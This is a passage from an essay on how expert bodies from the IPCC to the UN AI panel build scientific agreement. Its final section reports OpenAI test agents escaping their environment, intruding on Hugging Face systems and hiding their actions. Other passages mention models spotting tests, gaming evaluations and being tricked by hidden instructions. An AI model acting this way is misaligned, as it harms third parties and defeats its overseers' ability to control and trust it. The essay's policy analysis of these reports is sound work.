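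But it took 31 years, and on other questions the IPCC made slower progress or became less certain. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C only in 2021. In 2013 it also thought a system of Atlantic currents that warms Europe was very unlikely to collapse this century. By 2021 it had only medium confidence that the system would not collapse abruptly, though a scientific assessment can be useful even when it makes people less sure.

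The IPCC also gained credibility because its forecasts were tested against later events. In *Chapter 1* of the 2021 report, Chen, Rojas and colleagues found that past projections of global temperature were broadly consistent with the temperatures that followed, especially after allowing for differences between projected and actual emissions.

This agreement has mattered most inside the UN climate talks. Delegates there do not usually question the view of the science that governments have approved in the IPCC, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026). They can therefore spend their time on targets and money, which they have argued about for more than 30 years. Chen and colleagues judged that the national pledges made by 2020 were too weak to keep warming well below 2°C.

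One of the IPCC's best-known findings is that, to stop warming at any chosen level, the world has to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to at least net zero, according to the *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*. This is the kind of conditional advice that Betz and Douglas both favour, and although it is clear, it leaves governments to choose the goal, which they can still argue about. A low-lying island might choose 1.5°C, while a country that depends on coal might accept more warming in return for slower change. They would also disagree about whether countries that industrialised early should cut their emissions first.

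As governments came to rely on the IPCC, they also fought harder over what it wrote, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to its central place in the negotiations. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the climate convention and dozens of other organisations. The full title of his memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), calls them "Contrary to the Interests of the United States". Trump's stated objection there concerns interests rather than evidence, but he has also called climate change a "con job", so even the factual question is not settled for every policymaker.

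### Biodiversity

Governments founded IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, in 2012 and modelled it partly on the IPCC. Its 2019 global assessment estimated that around a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. It also ranked the causes, from largest to smallest, as changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

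The ranking was useful because people who care about nature often campaign against different threats. It implies that a government could meet its climate targets and still lose many species if it kept clearing forests for farmland. The estimate of a million species was less certain. Scientists have studied birds and mammals closely but know little about most insects, so IPBES relied on what it called a "tentative" estimate that 10% of insect species were threatened.

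In 2022 governments agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030, partly because of this work. Their record gives some reason to doubt they will, since by 2020 the world had not fully met any of the 20 biodiversity targets they set in 2010. Governments knew enough in 2010 to set sensible targets, so a lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle to meeting them.

IPBES also started an argument about framing that more data could not have settled. Many researchers described the benefits of nature as "ecosystem services", a term that helped them put a price on things such as pollination. In 2018 experts involved in IPBES promoted a broader term, "nature's contributions to people", partly to make room for Indigenous knowledge and for benefits that are hard to measure in money. Critics replied that the older concept already covered these things and that a second term would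 confuse policymakers.

The United States is also leaving IPBES, the biodiversity body, according to IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations, UN agencies*. It is doing so even though IPBES has attracted much less public controversy than the IPCC.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient in the original Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. In May 2016 another WHO expert group, run jointly with the UN's food agency, also seemed to contradict IARC when it found that people were unlikely to face a cancer risk from glyphosate in their food.

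Much of the confusion came from the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people receive. IARC assesses hazards, so its categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. It puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate, and processed meat in the same category as tobacco, although smoking kills far more people than eating processed meat does.

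The joint WHO group assessed the risk from food. Its conclusion is compatible with IARC's, because a chemical could cause cancer in a worker who sprays it every day for years and still be harmless in the traces left on bread.

This explains only part of the dispute, because the European authority also assessed the hazard and reached a different conclusion from IARC. They had used different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, and looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. The European authority concentrated on pure glyphosate and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently, much as the three groups of pathologists had with the dioxin slides.

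The reviews made the political dispute worse in some ways. Environmental groups cited IARC, while manufacturers cited the regulators. American lawyers used IARC's classification in thousands of lawsuits, and in 2020 Bayer, which had bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, agreed to pay up to about $10 billion to settle many of them. In 2023 EU member states did not reach the majority needed to renew glyphosate's approval or to reject it, so the European Commission renewed it for ten years.

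AI experts could easily repeat this confusion. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen in a test, that is evidence of a hazard. The risk also depends on whether anyone would try, whether they could do the laboratory work and whether someone would stop them. If one body reports that a model is dangerous and another reports that an attack is unlikely, both may be right, but each side of the policy debate will quote the report that supports it. The experts could prevent some of this by saying at the start whether they had assessed the hazard or the risk.

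### The future of farming

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) addressed the far larger question of how agricultural knowledge and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and protect the environment. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, and about 400 experts worked on it for roughly three years.

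The final report, in 2008, argued that "business as usual is no longer an option". It called for more attention to small farmers, local knowledge and ecological farming methods, and was cautious about genetically modified (GM) crops. Biotechnology companies, including Monsanto and Syngenta, had already left the project because they thought the drafts neglected the benefits of their products. Fifty-eight governments approved the summary, but the American, Canadian and Australian governments had reservations about parts of it. The assessment never became a permanent body.

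Its experts had plenty of good research to review, but they were also choosing between views of what farming is for. Someone who mainly wants cheap food may favour large farms and new seeds, while someone who wants poor villages to control their own land may not. The report treated village control as central, so people who mainly wanted cheap food could reject its conclusions without disputing the research.

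Whether GM crops are safe to eat was a narrower question with a clearer answer. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that eating existing GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Many people still oppose these crops, some because they distrust the science and others because they object to companies owning patents on seeds, an objection that a finding about food safety cannot answer.

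### Does learning about a consensus change people's minds?

Many things changed at once in these cases, so it is hard to tell how much the experts' agreement influenced anyone. Psychologists have tested this more directly by telling people that scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest international test.

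The researchers asked 10,527 people, recruited online, what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The average guess was 85%. One group then read that 97% agree, the usual low estimate. A second group read the same figure and also that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. A control group read neither message. Everyone then answered questions about their own views.

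The table compares the people who read only the 97% message with the control group. The middle column gives the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The right-hand column converts this into the chance that a random reader of the message would score higher than a random member of the control group, assuming the answers followed a bell curve. 50% would mean that the message had no effect.

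| Outcome | Difference | Chance that the reader scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People therefore learned what scientists thought, but changed their own beliefs only slightly. The evidence weakly suggested that learning this did not affect their support for public action. Two earlier reviews of such experiments found a similar pattern in beliefs, and one of them found no effect on support for action. A few studies, mostly American, did find an effect on support.

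Conservatives and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates by more than other people did, mainly because they had started further from the truth, and the message did not make them more resistant. This is more encouraging than the result Rosenberg and colleagues obtained on AI, where each camp expected to be persuaded mainly by people like its own members. But people can more easily accept that scientists believe something than come to believe it themselves.

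The experiment is a limited guide to policymaking because participants read one short message and 68% of them had a university degree. A minister who works with a review body for years might learn far more, or might already have made voters a promise that the evidence cannot change.

The effect could also be weaker for AI, because many of the most disputed questions have no consensus close to 97% to report. In the climate study, adding the 88% figure did not increase people's worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: people already had a fairly accurate idea of that figure, and 88% may leave enough dissent to make it unconvincing. If the second reason is right, a report that two-thirds of AI experts expect some danger might persuade hardly anyone who already doubted it.

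### Why ozone was easier

Four conditions helped the ozone assessments. The experts had a narrow question, they could measure the important quantities, industry could develop affordable substitutes, and only a few companies made most of the chemicals. The other cases met fewer of these conditions:

| Subject | Narrow question? | Measurable? | Affordable substitutes? | Few producers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
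| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes on its cause, no on the response | Yes | Few at first, many more now | No, almost everyone causes emissions |
| Biodiversity | No | Partly, because most species are little studied | Few, because farms and cities need land | No |
| Glyphosate | Fairly, but experts asked different versions | Partly, because small increases in cancer are hard to detect | Some, often costlier or more toxic | No, many firms have made it since its patents expired |
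| Future of farming | No | Partly | Disputed | A few seed companies, but hundreds of millions of farms |

Experts agree more easily when the question is narrow and the measurements are good. Once they agree, governments can act more easily if the harmful product has substitutes and few producers. On the cause of warming, the IPCC largely had a narrow question and good measurements, but governments lacked substitutes and faced many producers. This fits the IPCC's record of settling the cause while countries continued to fight over the response.

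These are only five cases, and it is easy to choose conditions after seeing which case went well. Ozone met all four conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. The glyphosate case suggests that a fairly narrow question is not enough if the experts disagree about what it means or which studies count.

The substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of policy. DuPont cut back its research on them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. Once it had substitutes to sell, it had much less to lose from a ban on CFCs. A government that waits for cheap alternatives before it considers a rule may find that nobody is trying to invent them.

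### How AI compares

AI as a whole is a broad subject, much more like the future of farming than like ozone, and the UN panel's experts consider everything from jobs to weapons. Experts could probably make real progress on narrower questions, such as how accurately training compute predicts a dangerous ability, or whether a particular safeguard survives attempts to remove it. They would make less progress on whether AI is good for humanity, which resembles the question that divided the agricultural assessment.

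AI researchers can measure the computing power a developer uses and the tasks a model completes, but they often depend on companies for access. Ozone scientists can take their own air samples. In 2018 they found that levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that WMO coordinates such long-term monitoring and supplies the results to the ozone experts.

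The nearest equivalent for AI is independent testing of models that companies have released. This testing can reveal little about models that a company uses only internally. Unlike ozone scientists, testers also have to deal with models that recognise tests and with tests that quickly become too easy.

CFCs had affordable substitutes, and a shopper in 1990 could switch to a CFC-free deodorant without noticing much difference. General-purpose AI models have no equally simple substitute that would keep all their benefits and remove their dangers. Some supporters of a halt on superintelligence argue that specialised AI could provide most of the benefits in medicine and science. The companies trying to build more general systems evidently expect them to be worth much more than specialised ones.

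Some smaller disputes have better substitutes. A developer could remove detailed information about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data, or let approved biologists use a powerful model online instead of publishing its weights. Experts could assess how well such measures work, what they cost and which researchers would be disadvantaged. The ozone treaty's technology panel did similar work for CFCs. That work was one of the most useful parts of the ozone model, and an AI review body that only described dangers would omit it.

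AI most resembles ozone in having few producers, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. But in the 1980s most CFC production was in the United States, western Europe and Japan, whose governments were allies. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and each government worries that restraint would help the other. Models are also much easier to copy than chemicals. A company can reduce the supply of CFCs by no longer making them, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

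The most promising subject for an AI review body would therefore be a specific dangerous ability that only a few unreleased models have, that outsiders can test for and that developers can limit cheaply. Experts might agree about it fairly quickly. Governments would have only a few companies to deal with, but they would have to act before any of those companies published its model's weights.

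## What have the first AI review bodies produced?

Both AI review bodies took on broad subjects, although experts on ozone and climate did best with narrow questions. The Safety Report has appeared in two full editions since January 2025, and the UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. A third group of experts met in Singapore and tried to agree only on what AI safety researchers should study next, which was an easier task.

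### How experts write the Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024. Bengio (2025) presented the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

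The first edition was slightly out of date when it appeared. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, but before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any the report described, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team later issued two short updates between editions, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) in October and *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) in November.

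Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They address what it can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. The writers aim to inform policy but make no specific policy recommendations.

More than 30 people wrote the chapters of the second edition and sent early drafts to outside specialists. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered all the comments but adopted them only "where appropriate".

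Governments can therefore comment on the text but cannot veto it. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. The British government supplies much of the secretariat, and Bengio reported that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), said the government would keep providing the secretariat until the report had a suitable international home.

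The writers included people on different sides of the policy debate. Bommasani and Casper wrote for both editions, though they took different sides on how much evidence a rule needs. Kapoor, who expects AI to change the economy over decades, also wrote for both, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. People who disagree about policy can evidently write a scientific assessment together. But the text does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views, so readers cannot tell what Casper or Kapoor would have written alone.

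Bengio and colleagues avoid recommending policies partly by describing the "challenges for policymakers" that each risk creates, which is a form of conditional advice. On loss of control, for example, they explain that keeping AI out of critical settings may sacrifice some of its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the danger if safeguards are inadequate.

The Safety Report covers the risks of AI but not its benefits, though the 2025 edition called those benefits "vast" and acknowledged that governments need to consider both. A minister who reads only this report will learn much more about the dangers of a medical chatbot than about how it might help patients.

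The second edition narrowed the scope further, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It did this partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Bengio argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. That makes sense, but focusing there also commits the experts to the questions on which they are least likely to agree.

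### How its wording changed

Ministers are more likely to read an executive summary than a whole report. The summaries of the two editions describe three contested risks as follows:

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Expert opinion varies greatly: some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously |
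| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give some help with known weapons, but real attempts still require substantial additional resources and expertise | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and it is difficult to tell how far material barriers still hold attackers back |
| Jobs | Many people could lose their current jobs, but many economists expect new work to offset some or all of the losses | Economists disagree: some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly |

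The description of loss of control changed the most. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) said that researchers debated the likelihood of this and other risks because they had different expectations about society's precautions and how fast AI would improve. The 2025 edition described three camps and called the probability of losing control "particularly contested".

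The 2025 edition also explained what the camps were arguing about. Some researchers have used mathematical models to argue that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to escape human control, because its overseers might interfere with the goal. The experts set out this argument and its weaknesses. Some of the main models wrongly assume that an AI system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. They also rely on the idea that an AI system has "goals", which researchers do not know how to observe directly.

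The 2026 summary leaves out the three camps and reports new evidence instead. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. The full chapter still describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as uncertain, but someone who read only the summary might not realise that some experts had considered the whole scenario implausible. That summer, an incident involving OpenAI's agents tested the claim that current systems could not pose the risk.

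In 2025 the experts stated that an attacker still needed much more than a chatbot to make a biological weapon. A year later they could not say how much the remaining barriers mattered. In the meantime, several developers had tested new models, failed to rule out that these could help novices make such weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

A developer's failure to rule out a danger is weaker evidence for it than a demonstration would be. A company that fears missing a real danger much more than raising a false alarm will add safeguards even when the probability of danger is low. Bengio and colleagues report the companies' decisions accurately, but a hurried reader could easily take them as proof that the models can teach people to make weapons. The 2025 edition notes that much of the relevant research is also classified, which limits what anyone can assess publicly.

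The change on jobs is subtler. In 2025 the summary attributed the hopeful view to "many economists" and mentioned none who rejected it. In 2026 it gave both views equal space and added early evidence, which showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

More helpfully, the 2026 chapter explains where the economists disagree. They make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. Nobody can check either assumption yet, but a government can use them to decide what to watch for.

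The experts also changed how they described their disagreements. In 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and in 2026 that contributors "differ on some points". This might mean they disagreed less, but the second edition also had a narrower scope and some different contributors.

### What the UN asked its panel to do

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked its panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel reviews existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, and can add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. Its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to give an update and hear governments' views.

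The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel has left out autonomous weapons and any malicious use of biology or chemistry in the military domain. The panel can examine whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen but not whether it would help an army do so, although the research on both questions may be much the same. Governments that worry most about each other's use of AI will need another source of shared evidence.

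The panel's future is also uncertain. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, it may decide whether to continue the panel. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms, so the decision could come about halfway through their terms.

### The preliminary report

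The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' appointment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It sorts its findings into seven domains, which cover far more ground than the Safety Report:

| Domain | One of the panel's findings |
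|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes |
| The economy | Forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages |
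| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation of Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
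| Management, governance and reliability | Nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI into a requirement that regulators can measure |

The panel is most useful when it explains why similar uses of AI have different results. For example, it describes a randomised trial of AI tutors with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students with no AI, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, but the guided tutor reduced this problem. A school could use this result to choose between tutors without first deciding whether AI is good for education.

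The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This is hard to reconcile with Ressa's description of it as the minimum all members could accept. The panel's job includes documenting disagreements, but it did not say where its own members disagreed or how many objected. It described disagreements mainly among outside researchers, such as the economists whose forecasts differ widely.

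The panel was inconsistent about AI's effect on elections. In one passage it said that deepfakes had "heavily influenced" elections. In a later case study it explained that experts dispute how far AI was responsible in recent examples, and that each case is complicated. The second passage is better science, but a delegate preparing a speech could quote either.

At the end, the panel listed examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Besides jobs, productivity, biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance measures, these include:

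- the environmental effects of AI, because there is no standard way to measure and report them across the technology's whole life cycle;
- the global supply chain, from mining and chip-making to the disposal of old hardware;
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on society.

The last gap undermines some of the panel's earlier claims. The panel had written that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", with adverse consequences for democracy, but it admitted in its list of gaps that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI lead to such outcomes. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had more cautiously found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

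The panel's leaders used stronger language than the report. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The panel had found evidence of serious risks, but whether they are too high also depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. Ressa was entitled to a personal view, but readers of a press release about the panel's findings could easily mistake that view for one of the findings.

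### Many ways to build AI capacity

The panel has since turned to narrower subjects. It published a brief in September on the incident involving OpenAI's agents and another in November on how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, gives the November brief's main conclusion as "there is more than one pathway to AI capacity". A country does not have to develop its own frontier models, and applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits.

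Buying access to a foreign model may not be enough. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and their safety protections are easier to get around in some of them. The panel suggests that countries evaluate models with questions developed by native speakers. It also notes that computing power and the number of people trained don't fully measure a country's capacity, which also depends on relevant data, expertise and effective institutions.

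This brief comes closer to Pielke's honest broker than the July report did. The panel describes national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources, and leaves governments to choose among them according to their needs and priorities. The brief still starts from the question of how to benefit from AI, so it offers less to a government that wants to keep AI out of its schools.

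The subject also made neutrality easier, because one country can build a collection of texts in its own language while another buys computing power, and neither choice interferes with the other. By contrast, if one country lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, every other country is affected.

### Agreement on what to study

In May 2026, Singapore brought together AI experts from 13 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with Oskar Galeev. The document, which updates a 2025 edition, is explicitly "not a policy document" and excludes even research on AI policy.

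More than 100 people contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from several governments. They took part as individuals. The 14 members of the steering committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban the development of superintelligence, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The writers drew up a list of priorities from the Safety Report and other sources, then revised it over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement.

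The contributors grouped the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient when those efforts fail. On biological weapons, for instance, they want experiments that measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and better methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that nobody can easily train it back in.

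Casper and Mindermann explain the agreement partly by comparing AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. Some safety research gives a company little competitive advantage, and an accident anywhere can damage trust in the whole industry.

This was also easier than agreeing on policy because someone who expects AI to help terrorists and someone who doubts it can both want the same experiment. Each expects the result to support them, and they don't have to agree on what governments should do afterwards. The list is long too, so most people could find their own priorities on it. If a funder had money for only three projects, some of the disagreements would soon return.

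Even this group did not avoid policy entirely. It argues in its executive summary that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. This is a view about policy, though one many people would share, and it resembles the UN panel's demand for legal incentives.

### How the three compare

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
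|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Technical research on AI safety |
| Authorship | Over 30 independent writers, with one chair who has ultimate responsibility | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | A small writing team, with over 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society |
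| Stated certainty | Mostly cautious, with evidence gaps listed under each risk | Uneven, with some firm warnings and a list of gaps at the end | Confident about what to study, and sometimes alarming about the risks |
| Treatment of dissent | Describes rival views and sometimes explains their causes | Allows members to disagree but does not record their objections | Looks for points of broad agreement |

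The difference in certainty is clearest on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how far practical barriers still stop attackers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed the extent of the risk among its evidence gaps. In the same month, Casper and Mindermann wrote that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

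These statements can all be true, because an attack can be possible while its likelihood is unknown. But "may be possible" could describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in three. An official who read all three documents would probably take a different level of concern from each and would have no number for comparing them.

The UN panel and the Safety Report also interpret some of the research on jobs differently. The panel thought different institutions might explain the contrast between the American data on young workers and the Danish data. The Safety Report cites national studies from both countries that found no link between AI and overall employment, and treats the decline among young workers as a separate, more concentrated effect. On this account, much of the contrast may come from comparing young workers in certain jobs with a whole workforce. A government deciding whether to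 copy Danish labour policy would want to know which explanation is right.

Agreement among the three documents provides less confirmation than agreement among three separate reviews would, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. At least four other members of the UN panel contributed to the Safety Report's first edition, and Casper worked on both the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. The overlap is understandable, since few people know the subject well, and a shared group of authors helped in the case of ozone. But any blind spot these experts share may appear in all three documents.

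### Which disputes have an agreed answer?

The clearest answers concern models with published weights. All three documents agree that users can remove the safeguards from such models fairly easily, and that a developer cannot recall published weights. They also agree that publication helps researchers and developers adapt models to their own needs. Casper and Mindermann also estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed model can therefore expect it to appear in one with published weights within a year. People who oppose restrictions can no longer plausibly argue that the original safeguards will stay in place, but these findings don't settle whether companies should publish weights.

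There is also agreement that laboratory tests are a poor guide to how models behave in the real world. This weakens the case for licensing, which relies on audits that can find dangers before release. Licensing could still be useful, because a regulator could also inspect a company's security or monitor its models after release, but a licence based mainly on test scores would offer less protection than it seemed to.

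The findings give more support to advocates of transparency rules. Bengio and colleagues found that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, which is consistent with what the UN panel found about test data. Together, these findings confirm the main factual claim behind laws such as California's SB 53, but they don't show that the laws will work.

The evidence on resilience doesn't fully support either side. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents, so they consider it important to prepare society to absorb the damage. The Singapore contributors made resilience a separate research area in 2026 for a similar reason. This supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but both documents treat resilience as an addition to controls on AI, not a replacement for them.

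On several larger questions, the experts recorded that they had no agreed answer:

- **How fast will AI improve?** Bengio and colleagues thought that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.
- **How likely is loss of control?** Experts disagreed widely in 2025, and the 2026 edition still found too little evidence to tell whether today's worrying behaviour would develop into it.
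- **Will AI help attackers or defenders more?** Both editions of the Safety Report left this open for cyberattacks, even as evidence of real attacks accumulated.
- **What will happen to jobs in the long run?** Economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how much new work will appear.
- **Which rules work?** The UN panel had too little evidence to say.

The first two questions matter most to supporters and opponents of a halt on superintelligence, so neither side can claim that a review body has proved it right. The last matters to everyone who proposes a rule, and it affects the American argument over state laws. The 2025 Safety Report explicitly leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of AI development and adoption. The UN panel mentioned the compliance costs of contradictory national rules but did not estimate them. Legislators therefore cannot learn from either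 whether 50 sets of state laws would slow American AI.

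## Why did a UN finding on one AI incident draw a rival reading?

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated it.

The UN panel and its critics drew on much the same published facts and agreed on most of what the agents had done. But the panel took the incident as a warning that people could lose control of AI, while the critics blamed a company's failure to supervise its own test.

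### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. On the brief's web page, the experts call the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. By loss of control they mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

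In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said the three conditions for this had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and a permissive environment.

The panel drew two lessons. The "immediate lesson" was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel did not say in that sentence who had overlooked the practices. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may break their safety rules and hide what they did.

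The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when it might happen. It argued only that stopping these agents did not prove that people would keep control of more capable ones. That is true, but it would be true after any incident that people managed to stop.

The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. An AI failure can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options rather than recommendations.

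The UN's own news service dropped that distinction the same day, reporting the brief under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (reproduced by Global Issues, 2026). The headline had some basis in the press release, which quoted a panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

### Four complaints

Two weeks later, three researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a reply, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). It made four complaints.

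They asked why the panel had taken up this incident first, and why it had treated the incident as a problem of AI agents at all. In their view, the panel had presumed that something new had gone wrong, when this might have been a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent.

The panel had good reasons to choose the incident, which was serious, recent and unusually well documented. But how the incident looks depends on the list it was chosen from. It might seem fairly ordinary among security failures at technology companies, while it would be one of the most alarming cases of AI systems breaking their instructions. The panel could have explained which list it was using. One case also cannot show how common such behaviour is, although Bengio said it was not an isolated observation.

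Tucker and colleagues argued that the system had not failed, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules. They accused the panel of shifting the blame from the developer to the model.

The critics also objected to the panel's language. The panel had explained that words such as "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. Yet it later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. The critics are right that this attributes a motive, which the panel's disclaimer does not really cover.

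Their alternative also has problems. They hold that an agent's written reasoning reflects only which text is plausible given its training and the situation. Even if that is true, the text can affect what the agent does next, and a security team that finds an agent's notes contain a plan to hide something has a useful warning whether or not the agent has a mind. The claim that the system did "exactly what it was built to do" is true only if OpenAI wanted it to attack another company. Researchers use the word "misalignment" for this gap between what developers want and what their training produces.

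The critics wanted more attention to legal liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They argued that corporate misbehaviour was already reason enough to act, so nobody needed to rely on a disputed story about catastrophe.

The panel had discussed civil liability in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote. It called liability an established way to place some costs on those responsible, then listed difficulties in applying it to advanced AI, including proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses "too large for a single firm to cover".

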